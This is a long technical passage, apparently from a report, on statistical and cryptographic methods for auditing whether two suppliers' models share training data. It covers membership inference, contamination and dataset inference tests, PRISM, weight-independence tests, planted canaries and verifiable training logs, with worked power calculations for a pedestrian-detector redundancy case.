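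A language model kept more trace of the exact text. With relatives present in both cases, the AUC for detecting the record itself was 0.75 on CC-News and 0.52 on CIFAR-10. To test whether the task or the kind of data caused this difference, the researchers trained the same small language model in two ways on the same news texts, with paraphrases as relatives. The AUC was 1.00 when the model learned to predict the text and 0.53 when it learned to classify it. A pedestrian detector is probably closer to the classifier because it learns to assign labels and positions, but the researchers did not test one.

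If so, the assessor has little chance of learning whether Supplier B used one of A's frames or the frame beside it. That hardly matters for a redundancy argument, but the assessor still needs to detect that both suppliers used the same drive. On CIFAR-10, a test for the presence of relatives caught 57% of the families. A positive result was about 3.2 times as likely with relatives as without them, which implies a false-positive rate of about 18%. A negative result would therefore lower a 50% probability of sharing to about 34%. On a set of Wikipedia passages, where the test had 88% power and an 11% false-positive rate, a negative result would lower the same 50% to about 12%. Both tests relied on reference models trained with the same recipe as the target.

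### Training on paraphrases

A paraphrase keeps the content of a text but changes nearly all of the wording, so MinHash will not find it, and membership tests may not either. When Liu and colleagues replaced the natural CC-News relatives with paraphrases that had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.01 to the original passages, the share of passages wrongly classified as members of the training data fell to 10%, only twice the nominal 5% rate.

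The low figure does not show that models learn nothing from paraphrases, because how much of a trace a paraphrase leaves depends on the training. In the CC-News experiment, the models saw each text once. In the experiment on news texts, the small language model trained on its data several times, and the presence of paraphrases was easy to detect, with an AUC of 0.89.

In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) studied paraphrases because a developer accused of copying might have reworded the texts before training. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on texts from five sources, either in the original wording or as paraphrases written by other language models. Then they ran eight membership tests on the original texts. The main results are for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources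 by training only a small set of added parameters.

| Average over eight tests, range over five sources | Trained on the originals | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| Power at a 1% false-positive rate | 4% to 6% | 2% to 3% |

The models still learned from the paraphrases. Ertan and colleagues had other language models grade answers to questions about the content. The average score was 52.8 after training on paraphrases, 49.5 after training on the originals and 47.8 after training on neither. These grades are noisy, so the difference between the first two may mean little, but there is no sign that rewording removed what the models could learn.

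The tests still reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after the model was trained on paraphrases with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of its parameters. Paraphrasing therefore weakens these tests but does not always make them fail.

Even the loss of power under LoRA would matter in an audit. In the earlier example with 10,000 records, a 1% false-positive rate and 100 positives, 5% power gave an upper bound of 4.1% on the shared fraction. If the shared records are paraphrases and the power is only 2.5%, the bound rises to about 11%.

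Ertan and colleagues limit their findings to text. The nearest equivalent for driving footage may be a second recording of the same street on another day, or a scene redrawn by an image generator. These experiments don't show how much power a membership test would lose on such images.

### What should count as a member

So far, a member has meant a record in a model's training data. That definition suits a dispute over copying, but it is too narrow for an assessor worried about shared influence. Suppose Supplier A's 200,000 images are 20 frames from each of 10,000 clips, and Supplier B trained on one neighbouring frame from each clip. The suppliers have no exact images in common, even though their images come from the same 10,000 clips.

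Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, count near-duplicates as members too, since a language model that trained on a slightly altered copy of a text has still learned from what the text contains. They choose a measure of distance d and a tolerance ε, and call a text x a member if the training data contains any text y with

d(x, y) ≤ ε

With ε = 0, this is the ordinary definition of membership. A larger ε makes non-membership a stronger claim, because the training data must contain nothing within ε of x. An assessor who says that two suppliers share no data should therefore state the distance measure and the tolerance. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) shows that membership tests remain unreliable under such a definition if someone has manipulated the records near the one being tested.

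Rezaei and Liu conclude that membership attacks identify memorised subpopulations, meaning groups of similar records, more reliably than single records. They found the images most similar to known CIFAR-10 members and checked how often attacks mistook these neighbours for members. For LiRA on one network, the false-positive rate was about 0.011% on ordinary non-members and about 100 times higher on the neighbours. For another attack, the neighbours' rate was about 1,800 times higher than that of ordinary non-members.

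That is closer to what matters for redundancy, because two detectors that learned from the same kind of scene may both fail on it. But a rate 100 times higher than 0.011% is still only about 1%, so LiRA at that threshold missed nearly all of the neighbours. A negative result would be almost no evidence about whether B's detector had learned from similar scenes.

The unit of comparison can also be made too large. If the tolerance is wide enough, any two pedestrian detectors share data, since both learned from pictures of people near roads. An assessor could instead define sharing by its effect, and ask whether Supplier B's detector would make different mistakes if it had never trained on A's clips or anything like them. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) shows why the test has to exclude similar clips too. It measures a record's self-influence, which is how much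 the model's performance on that record depends on having trained on it. The average was 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with near-duplicates, because the near-duplicates carried part of the influence. Removing one frame at a time could therefore make a whole clip look unimportant.

An assessor without the training records can't measure influence this way, because it requires retraining B's detector without the clips. The assessor can use distance instead, but it can mislead in both directions. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, copies with a conflicting label made the target image easier to detect as a member and lowered the classifier's accuracy on it, while copies with the right label had the opposite effect. If Supplier A's annotators left out a half-hidden pedestrian and Supplier B's annotators drew a box around her in the same frame, a duplicate search would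 find an exact match, even though the two detectors learned opposite things from that frame.

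## Contamination tests and dataset-level inference

A membership test on one record is usually little better than guessing, and a duplicate search needs datasets that may no longer exist. But an assessor seldom cares about one record. If Supplier B trained its detector on the 200,000 images that Supplier A kept, those images should score slightly higher on a membership test, on average, than similar images not used in training. Contamination tests pool many records to detect this small difference for a particular benchmark, and dataset inference does the same for any collection of records.

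### How pooling strengthens a weak signal

Suppose that training on a record shifts its membership score by 0.05 standard deviations. This shift is almost useless for telling whether a single record was in the training data. The AUC is about 0.51, close to what Duan and colleagues found for the loss attack on their largest Pythia model. At a 5% false-positive rate, the power is 5.5%.

Now suppose the assessor has n suspect records and n held-out records, which resemble the suspect records but were certainly not in the training data. Averages vary less than single scores. The difference between two averages of n independent scores has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations, so if training shifts each score by d standard deviations, the expected test statistic is

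z = d / √(2/n) = d√(n/2)

With d = 0.05 and n = 10,000, z is about 3.5. A one-sided test at the 5% level is positive when z exceeds 1.645, so the test's power is about 97%.

Pooling also magnifies every other average difference, including those too small to affect the verdict on any single image. If the suspect images are slightly harder than the held-out ones and therefore score 0.05 standard deviations less like members, this shift cancels the one from membership, and the test's power falls from 97% to 5%.

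### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test for contamination without held-out data. Most benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A language model that wasn't trained on the benchmark should have no tendency to give the published order a higher probability than any other, but a model trained on the published file may have learned that order.

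The assessor needs the published file and the model's log probability for any sequence of text. The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark, in which case every order is equally likely to have the highest probability. The assessor splits the benchmark into groups of consecutive questions, such as 50 groups of 20, and computes for each group i

s_i = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled order)

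where the average covers about 50 random shuffles within the group. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average of s_i across the groups is above zero. A simpler version ranks the published order of the whole file among m shuffles, but its p-value can never be lower than 1/(m + 1).

Oren and colleagues measured the test's power by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, with ten test sets inserted. The test detected all seven sets inserted at least 10 times, with p-values of 2e-11 or less, but missed all three inserted once, with p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at around four copies.

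They also tested four public models of the time on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. They acknowledged that such results are not direct evidence of absence, but used the test's measured power to argue that the models had probably not seen most of these benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times. This is the right way to interpret a negative result, although the power was measured on only one small model. It also doesn't rule out that each developer trained on the same benchmark once, which would be enough for their models to share training data.

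*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks, at a stricter threshold of 0.001, and reported contamination in every open model it covered except one. The models that tested positive included instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose base versions had mostly tested negative in the earlier study. The extra training or the choice of benchmarks could explain the difference. Some positives could also be false, because the test assumes that a benchmark's examples are in arbitrary order. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, violate that assumption.

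The ordering test cannot detect a benchmark whose questions the developer shuffled before training, or stored as separate documents that ended up far apart in the training data. The paper claims to detect only verbatim copies. It notes that a model may instead have learned from a benchmark's source, such as the Wikipedia articles behind a set of reading questions. Translating or reformatting the questions could also make contamination harder to detect, but the paper does not measure how much harder.

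This test has no obvious version for the two pedestrian detectors. Each processes one frame at a time and assigns no probability to a sequence of frames, so the order of Supplier A's files does not affect the detector's output.

### Dataset inference

Researchers introduced dataset inference for classifiers in 2021. The method relied on the fact that a classifier's training examples tend to lie farther from the boundaries between classes than new examples do. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models by pooling existing membership attacks.

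The assessor needs a suspect collection, a private held-out collection from the same distribution, and the model's losses or token probabilities. The assessor computes 52 membership scores for every record, many of them close variants of one another, and splits both collections in half. The assessor then fits a linear regression on the first halves to find the combination of scores that best separates suspect records from held-out ones. The regression must be refitted for each kind of text, because a score that works on philosophy papers can do worse than guessing on biomedical abstracts. Finally, the assessor uses a t-test to compare the average combined scores of the suspect and held-out records in the second halves. The null hypothesis is that the suspect records look no more like members of the training data than the held-out records do.

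Maini and colleagues tested this on 20 sources in the Pile, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. With 1,000 records from each collection, the test detected all 20 sources at a p-value threshold of 0.1, often with p-values below 1e-30. More than half of the sources needed only about 100 records. When the model had seen neither collection, every p-value was above 0.1. But those checks used only 500 records from each collection, so a small mismatch between the collections was less likely to cause a false positive.

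The procedure also has a feature that favours negative results. The assessor repeats the t-test on ten random splits of the records and combines the ten p-values as

p_combined = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀)

If every split gives a p-value of 0.02, the combined value is about 0.18, and the test is negative even at the 0.1 threshold. That caution is reasonable before accusing a developer of copying, but it makes a negative result weaker evidence that the model was not trained on the data.

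*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to texts ranging from single sentences to collections of 500 documents, and reported the AUC for each type of text. It used 10 scores instead of 52. The regression was trained on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, which an assessor without training records would rarely have. The table gives some of the results for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

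| Source | AUC, one paragraph | AUC, 500 documents |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.557 | 0.943 |
| Wikipedia | 0.553 | 0.850 |
| HackerNews (forum posts) | 0.514 | 0.709 |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| GitHub code | 0.494 | 0.497 |

Pooling made arXiv papers easy to detect but didn't help detect GitHub code, because individual paragraphs of code had no signal to add up. Puerto and colleagues put the minimum useful AUC for a paragraph at about 0.51. Their results are hard to reconcile with those of Maini and colleagues, who detected all 20 sources using the same family of models. The 42 extra scores may explain some of the difference. An assessor can't assume that a method with perfect results in one study will have high power on another collection.

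Repeated training helps the assessor here too. When Puerto and colleagues trained a smaller Pythia model for four further passes on new documents, the AUC with 500 documents rose to 0.997 on Wikipedia and 0.885 on GitHub. Perception models are usually trained on each image many times, so pooling might work well for them, but these experiments covered only text.

*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a newer variant that requires less access. The assessor needs only the model's output text and permission to fine-tune the model. They then fine-tune it on part of the suspect dataset and measure how much its outputs change on the rest. The change is larger if the model had already trained on the dataset.

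### Why partial use defeats pooling

So far the calculation has assumed that the developer used every suspect record. If the developer used only a fraction s of them, the unused records dilute the average, and

z = s × d√(n/2)

The table keeps the earlier values, with a shift of 0.05 standard deviations and 10,000 records on each side.

| Fraction of suspect records used | Expected z | Power at the 5% level |
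|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 97% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 55% |
| 20% | 0.7 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 7% |

If the developer used a fifth of the records, the assessor would need 25 times as many records to get back to 97% power. That is 250,000 on each side, but Supplier A kept only 200,000 images.

Dividing the suspect records into smaller groups does not help much. Suppose the assessor splits the 10,000 records into five groups by city, and Supplier B used only one group. A separate test on that group, with 2,000 held-out records to match, has 47% power. But the assessor does not know which group B used, so they have to test all five. Using a threshold of 1% for each test, to keep the overall false-positive rate near 5%, gives about a 23% chance of detecting the group that B used.

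Even if the suspect and held-out averages were identical, as expected when nothing is shared, the true average shift could still be as high as 0.023 standard deviations at 95% confidence. Dividing by d = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 47% on the fraction used. With all 200,000 of Supplier A's images and as many held-out images, the bound would be about 10%, or some 20,000 shared images. Both bounds depend on knowing d. If training on an image shifts its score by only 0.02 standard deviations, the test on 10,000 records gives no bound, because the result would be compatible with all of them having been used.

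Puerto and colleagues tested mixed collections on a model fine-tuned to answer questions, where even single sentences were fairly easy to detect (AUC 0.79). Their method still recognised the collections as used when 20% of the questions were of the wrong kind, but at 50% it was right only half the time. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) explicitly excludes developers who trained on fewer than half of the suspect samples, on the grounds that dataset inference is unsuited to that problem. That limit may be acceptable to a copyright holder but not to someone assessing redundant channels, because developers routinely filter and subsample the data they buy. A channel trained on a third of a large dataset could still have learned the dataset's gaps.

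### Two tests on collections with a known history

Another contamination test, *PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024), compares a model's confidence on benchmark questions with its confidence on paraphrases of them. A language model rewords each question, and the model under test answers both versions and judges whether its own answers are correct. The probability it gives to "Yes" is its confidence. The null hypothesis is that the model's average confidence is no higher on the original questions than on the paraphrases. The test reports contamination if a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.05.

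In a controlled trial, the researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the answers to 1,000 biology questions. The contamination test gave p-values of 6e-8 and 2e-4 on those questions, and 0.75 or more on 400 questions the models had not seen. The researchers then ran the test on ten public models and six benchmarks, and 24 of the 60 combinations were positive, compared with the three expected by chance. The paper's text describes p-values of 0.05 or higher as no significant evidence of contamination, but its printed algorithm returns "not Contaminated" for them. A program that followed the algorithm would therefore report any contamination the test missed as no contamination.

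Shetty and colleagues also ran this test in the experiment where dataset inference missed three of the five collections that a model had trained on. The training data included 500 to 650 documents from each collection and 6 billion tokens of other text. The table gives the p-values before and after that training. A good test would have high values in the "before" columns and low values in the "after" columns.

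| Collection | Dataset inference, before | Dataset inference, after | PaCoST, before | PaCoST, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 0.604 | 0.775 | 3e-13 | 0.045 |
| HackerNews | 0.395 | 0.022 | 0.683 | 0.999 |
| arXiv papers | 0.781 | 0.083 | 0.158 | 0.122 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.642 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Reddit | 0.437 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 4e-9 |

At the 0.05 threshold, dataset inference detected two of the five collections, HackerNews and Common Crawl. At the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues used, it would have detected four, still without a false positive. Five collections are too few to establish the test's power. With two detections out of five, the 95% confidence interval for power runs from about 5% to 85%, so an assessor who used 40% as the power in a likelihood ratio would be relying on very little evidence.

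For every collection, PaCoST gave the same result before and after the model was trained on it. The result was positive both times for biomedical papers, Common Crawl and Reddit, and negative both times for the other two. This is probably because the paraphrases differ from the originals in style as well as in membership, so a model can be more confident about the original wording without having trained on it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because PaCoST was designed for questions with answers, and Shetty and colleagues had to change its prompts to use it on ordinary documents. Still, an assessor who took the two negative results after training as evidence that the model had not trained on those collections would have been wrong about both.

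The test would also have trouble detecting contamination if a developer had reworded the benchmark before training. The assessor's paraphrase might then be as close to the training text as the original is, leaving no difference in confidence to detect.

### Making the held-out set

Shetty and colleagues could run dataset inference because they had reserved part of each collection before training. Without such a reserve, an assessor has to use unpublished drafts or Supplier A's unreleased clips, which have the drawbacks described earlier.

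Even a random split may not make the suspect and held-out sets similar enough. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger and divided them at random. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of the posts, then ran dataset inference on others it had not seen, using the rest as the held-out set. The test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the unseen posts, with a p-value of 0.002 when they took five passages from each post and below 0.001 when they took more. They attribute this to each post having its own topic and vocabulary. Treating passages from one post as independent records probably made the error worse.

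Their remedy was to generate the held-out set. They cut the suspect texts into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tuned a language model on some of them. For each remaining passage, they gave that model the beginning and had it write an ending. They used the real endings as the suspect set and the generated endings as the held-out set.

Generated endings never perfectly match real ones, so a second step tries to correct for the difference. One classifier learns to tell real endings from generated ones using only the text, and another also uses membership scores from the model under test. If the second classifier does better, the improvement should come from membership. The null hypothesis is that the membership scores do not improve the classification.

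On the blog posts, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts that the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts that it had not. At the 0.05 threshold, it also correctly classified both members and non-members from all 16 sources in the Pile that Zhao and colleagues tried. But four of the 16 non-member p-values were between 0.06 and 0.09, although the text of the paper puts them all above 0.1. Those four would have been false positives at Maini and colleagues' threshold.

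The method's failures are more worrying for a redundancy argument. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their generator with simpler ones, including one that paraphrased the texts with GPT-4, the p-value was 1.0, the most reassuring result possible, whether or not the model had trained on the data. The generated text was so easy to recognise that the membership scores could add nothing. An assessor who gets a high p-value therefore has to show that the test would have detected sharing with the same generator, for example by running it on data that the model is known to have used.

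Łapacz and colleagues repaint images with a generator for the same purpose. No one appears to have tried either approach on driving footage and a pedestrian detector. The generator would then also have to reproduce the noise and lens distortion of Supplier A's cameras.

### What a clean benchmark implies about the rest

All of these tests start from a chosen dataset. Public benchmarks are a popular choice because they are easy to obtain, but they are poor samples of a developer's training data, since developers often remove benchmark questions so that their scores are valid. If two suppliers both excluded a public set of 5,000 test images from their training data, a contamination test on those images would correctly be negative for both detectors, even if the suppliers had trained them on the same several million other frames.

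Oren and colleagues tested Pythia 1.4B for contamination on eight benchmarks, and every p-value was at least 0.36. But all the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so two of different sizes could both pass every benchmark test while sharing all of their training data.

A positive result is better evidence about the rest of the training data than a negative one. If two models both trained on the same obscure test set, they may well have got it from the same scrape of the web, along with much other data. If neither did, the assessor has learned only about that test set, which may be a few thousand records out of billions. To draw conclusions about the rest, the assessor would need a random sample of at least one developer's training data, and a public benchmark isn't one.

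## Tests and records that could support a claim of absence

Contamination tests and dataset inference look for traces of training, so a negative result supports a claim of absence only to the extent that the test would have detected those traces. To claim that Supplier B never used Supplier A's images, an assessor would do better with a method that reports absence only when it finds evidence of it. One such test works on finished language models. Other methods must be set up before training starts, either by planting marked records in the data or by arranging to log every step.

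### PRISM and the ranking of documents

The null hypothesis of PRISM, a test by Shetty and colleagues, is that the model was trained on the collection. The test relies on the documents' order of difficulty, which tends to be similar for two models that have never seen the collection. Training on the collection disturbs this order because the model improves most on the documents that were hardest for it.

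The measure of difficulty is Min-K%++, a refinement of the Min-K% score. For each token in a document,

z = (log p − μ) / σ

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token. The other two quantities are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over all the tokens that the model could have predicted at that point, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The document's score is the average z of the K% of tokens with the lowest values.

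This adjustment separates tokens that are surprising in context from tokens at positions where any token would be unlikely. Suppose two tokens both have a log probability of −8. One is a surname in a place where thousands of surnames would fit, so μ might be −7 and σ 1.5, which gives a z of about −0.7. The other appears where the model gave a different word a 99% probability, and its z is about −10.

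PRISM compares the model under test, the target, with two other models. The first, the reference, is known not to have trained on the collection. The second, the distilled reference, is a copy of the reference that the assessor trains on the collection while teaching it to imitate the target's predictions. This copy approximates how the target would behave if it had trained on the collection.

The assessor scores every document with all three models and computes the rank correlation r between the target's scores and those of each other model. A value of 1 means that two models put the documents in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The test statistic is

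Δ = r(reference, target) − r(distilled reference, target)

A positive Δ means the target ranks the documents more like a model that never saw them. To judge whether Δ could be positive by chance, the assessor uses a bootstrap, drawing 10,000 new samples of documents from the collection, with replacement, and recomputing Δ for each. The p-value is one plus the number of samples in which Δ is zero or negative, divided by 10,001. If it is below 0.05, the test rules the collection out.

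Shetty and colleagues tried this on eight collections that the original Pythia models had never seen, including arXiv papers, court opinions and Enron emails. PRISM correctly ruled out all eight for four Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. The researchers then tested the further-trained model on which dataset inference had missed three of five collections. This was the 410-million-parameter Pythia model after further training on part of each of the eight collections. PRISM ruled out none of the parts used in that training. It correctly ruled out seven of the eight held-back parts and was inconclusive about the eighth, a set of biomedical papers.

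### How far to trust a favourable result from PRISM

These results depend heavily on the reference. Shetty and colleagues repeated the test on four of the collections, using references of different sizes.

| Reference model | Unused collections ruled out (correct) | Used collections ruled out (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 160 million parameters | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
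| 1 billion parameters | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

With the smallest reference, PRISM ruled out the same three collections whether or not the model had trained on them, so the result gave no information about training. This is probably because a small distilled reference cannot imitate the target well, so its correlation with the target is low in both cases. Shetty and colleagues recommend a reference with enough capacity but give no rule for how much is enough.

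Shetty and colleagues also tuned the test on the model that they later used to check it for errors. The assessor trains the distilled reference both to imitate the target and to learn the text, with a weight that sets the balance between them. They chose a weight of 0.7 for imitation because lower values risked wrongly ruling out Wikipedia articles that the further-trained model had used. Wikipedia is not among the eight collections in the main results, but the model is the same. Even if the eight collections were independent trials, finding no wrong exclusions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true wrong-exclusion rate as high as 31%. At that rate, a result that ruled out sharing would lower a 50% probability of sharing only to about 24%.

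The formal null hypothesis is about Δ, not training, so the 5% threshold limits wrong exclusions only if training on a collection makes Δ zero or negative, which isn't guaranteed. For the further-trained model, the estimated Δ was positive for five of the eight collections it had trained on. For the arXiv papers it was 0.054, but 500 documents were too few to distinguish that from zero, so the test was inconclusive (p = 0.11). Adding documents could make a wrong exclusion more likely. If 0.054 is the true value, 2,000 documents would bring the p-value to about 0.01, and PRISM would wrongly rule the papers out.

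A simpler test in the same paper compared the target's average Min-K%++ score with the distilled reference's. It classified all eight collections as unused by the further-trained model, which had used them all. Reversing the null hypothesis does not prevent this error if the statistic also responds to other differences between the models, such as their size.

PRISM also assumes that a model trained on either all of a dataset or none of it. If Supplier B had used a tenth of the images, most of the ranking would probably stay the same, and the test could rule out the whole set. Even a correct exclusion can be too narrow to help. PRISM ruled out most of the held-back documents, although the model had trained on other documents from the same collections. Similarly, if a detector had trained on every second clip from a drive, the test could correctly rule out the clips in between.

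Applying PRISM to the two detectors would require replacing Min-K%++ with another score, because Min-K%++ needs a probability for every possible token and detectors do not produce these. The choice of score matters a good deal. On biomedical papers, training lowered the correlation with an independent model by 0.51 when Shetty and colleagues used Min-K%++, but by 0.07 when they used the plain loss.

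The assessor would also need a reference detector that had certainly never trained on Supplier A's images. One finished before Supplier A recorded the images would qualify, but older networks tend to be weaker, and weak references produced the wrong exclusions in the table. To check the test, the assessor could train a copy of B's detector on A's images and confirm that the test no longer ruled out such training.

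### Tests that compare weights

Some tests compare two finished models without any candidate data. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test the null hypothesis that two models started from separate random weights. Models that did count as independent even if they trained on identical data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs.

The test uses the fact that the order of the hidden units in a network layer is arbitrary, so swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. If two models started from separate random weights, there is no reason for similar units to be in the same positions. But if one model is an adapted copy of the other, each unit usually still resembles the unit in the same position in the original. The test pairs up the units of the two models by similarity, then computes the rank correlation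 between the positions of the paired units. If the models started separately, every pairing is equally likely, so the test gives an exact p-value whatever data the models were trained on.

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than the Llama 2 model it came from, so traces of a common origin can survive extensive later training.

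They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, starting from separate random weights and presenting the data in different orders. They ran four versions of the test at four points in training, and only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. This result is correct by the paper's definition, even though the two models shared their entire training dataset.

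A high p-value from this test is therefore not evidence about whether the channels share training data. In a redundancy argument, the statement "the channels passed an independence test" would be easy to misread, because it could be true of two detectors trained on the same 200,000 images.

The test compares weights, so it might well reveal a different form of sharing, in which both suppliers adapted the same published image network. The assessor would need the weights of both detectors, and the exact version of the test works only if they have the same architecture. A second version handles different architectures and can identify single layers that one model took from another, but its p-values have not been proven valid. Someone would also need to measure the power of both versions on detectors, since Zhu and colleagues ran their experiments on language models.

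Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order of the training data to test whether one model derives from another. Later examples tend to leave stronger traces, so a derived model should give higher probabilities, on average, to examples used late in the original's training. If the original's developer shuffled the data at random, a correlation between probability and order is evidence that the other model derives from that training run.

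A model trained separately on the same data in a different order should show no such correlation. Kuditipudi and colleagues use models trained on almost identical data as their independent references. So two channels with the same training data could also pass this test.

The same experiments revealed an apparent error in a public training record. The documentation for one Pythia model gives a version of the Pile without duplicates as its training data, but the model's probabilities follow the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 1e-60. If so, anyone who relied on the documentation would have the wrong list of training data.

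### Why weights alone cannot prove absence

Even with complete access to Supplier B's weights and unlimited computing power, an assessor could not prove that a particular image was absent from training, because different data can produce the same weights. This property is called forgeability. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined it in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* because developers sometimes have to show that a model no longer depends on a record they were asked to delete.

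Neural networks usually learn in small updates, each computed from a batch of examples. In the simplest method,

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

An example's gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss on that example. The update depends only on the average gradient over the batch. In a model with a single weight, two examples with gradients of 2 and 4 produce the same update as two with gradients of 3 and 3, so nobody could tell from the weights which pair the developer had used.

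With millions of weights, an exact match is much harder to find, but someone with a large pool of images can search for a batch that comes close. Supplier B could replace every batch that contained one of Supplier A's images, creating a training history that omits them and ends at nearly the same weights. The credibility of this history depends on how much mismatch the assessor will attribute to rounding error. Thudi and colleagues concluded that even the sequence of weights from the whole of training cannot formally prove that a data point was absent. In their view, a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed.

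Forgeability means that no one can prove absence from the weights, but statistical evidence is still possible. A supplier that merely lost its records has no reason to construct a false history, and a good test can still show which history is more likely. Forgeability is also somewhat less worrying for an assessor of redundant channels, because if two histories lead to exactly the same weights, the detector will make the same mistakes whichever history is true.

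### Planting records before anyone trains on them

Setting a false-positive rate is difficult mostly because comparison data that match the suspect data are hard to find. A data owner can avoid this problem by adding random marks to the data before anyone else obtains them. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) sets out the conditions under which such planted records, often called canaries, give a sound test.

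The owner draws a mark at random from N equally likely alternatives and adds it to the data. To test a model later, the owner computes its loss on all N alternatives and ranks them. The test is positive if the real mark is among the k with the lowest loss. If the model never trained on the marked data, its behaviour cannot depend on which mark the owner happened to draw. At most k of the N alternatives can have such a low rank, so

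false-positive rate ≤ k / N

With 1,000 possible marks and k = 10, the rate is at most 1%. The owner does not need reference models, known non-members or knowledge of how the developer trained the model. A model may behave oddly on a few marks, but a random draw will seldom pick one of them.

The bound requires the owner to draw the mark at random and keep it from influencing anything else the model might learn from. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where only a program collecting data would read it. For driving footage, the equivalent might be a faint random pattern in the pixels.

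An assessor who wants to show absence also needs a test with high power. Zhang and colleagues report no measured power for planted records, but the owner can measure it by training models on marked data and counting how many of the marks the test detects.

Suppose that Supplier A planted a separate mark in each of 200 clips, chosen at random from its 10,000, before anyone else could obtain them, and that in trials on A's own detectors, the test found a mark 40% of the time when its clip had been used in training, with a 1% false-positive rate. If two of the 200 marks tested positive on Supplier B's detector, the number expected from false positives alone, the 95% upper bound on the fraction of clips that B used would be about 5%. Because each mark represents a whole clip, the similarity of neighbouring frames does not weaken the bound.

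The 40% has to hold after whatever Supplier B does to the images. Cropping or recompression could erase a faint pattern while leaving every pedestrian intact, so A should repeat its trials on edited copies. The number of marked images matters too. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a watermark, a statistical pattern spread through a whole text, is detectable when watermarked text makes up as little as 5% of a model's training text. A's images could easily make up less than 5% of B's training data, so that evidence might not show that the test had enough power.

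Marks are also specific to the copies they were added to. If both suppliers bought footage from one fleet operator and A marked its copies after delivery, B's copies would carry no marks. A test for A's marks would then be negative even if both suppliers had trained on the same drives. Marks could reveal the shared source only if the operator added them before selling the footage to either supplier.

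### Logging the training itself

A complete training record would be better than any of these tests if the assessor could trust it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that makes a false record hard to produce. For every update, a program on the trainer's computers logs short fingerprints of the batch, and of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. The optimiser state includes any running averages that guide the updates. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. The program then picks a random 1% of the updates, which the trainer cannot predict, repeats them from the declared data, and checks that it gets the same results.

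The log also contains a hash of every fixed-length run of tokens in the training data. To check whether the trainer used a text, a verifier hashes the runs in that text and looks for the hashes in the log. Two different runs may occasionally have the same hash, which can make an unused text seem present but cannot cause a false finding of absence.

The log can support a claim of absence only if the trainer cannot use undeclared data unnoticed. If each update independently has a 1% chance of being repeated as a check, and repeating a false update always exposes it, a trainer who makes k false updates goes undetected with probability 0.99^k. Training on Supplier A's 200,000 images in undeclared batches of 100 would take 2,000 updates, and the chance of hiding them all would be about 2 in a billion. But a single undeclared batch of 100 images would go undetected 99% of the time. Even this log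 can therefore show only that undeclared sharing was limited, not that there was none.

Liu and Sharma prove a weaker guarantee for the worst case, in which a trainer alters a few weights without changing the weights' fingerprint. But training on undeclared images would normally also change the optimiser's state, which the program checks in full when it repeats an update. In experiments on language models, repeating 1% of updates almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that other researchers had found sufficient to corrupt a model. For a model with 2 billion parameters, logging increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

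Liu and Sharma claim that their system protects against a trainer who falsely says it withheld a record, but only when the verifier has access to the training data and procedure. They do not claim this protection when the trainer releases only the weights. The verifier also needs the starting weights. In the practical version of the system, the verifier must assume that the trainer cannot forge the behaviour of a deliberately obscured program running on the trainer's own computers.

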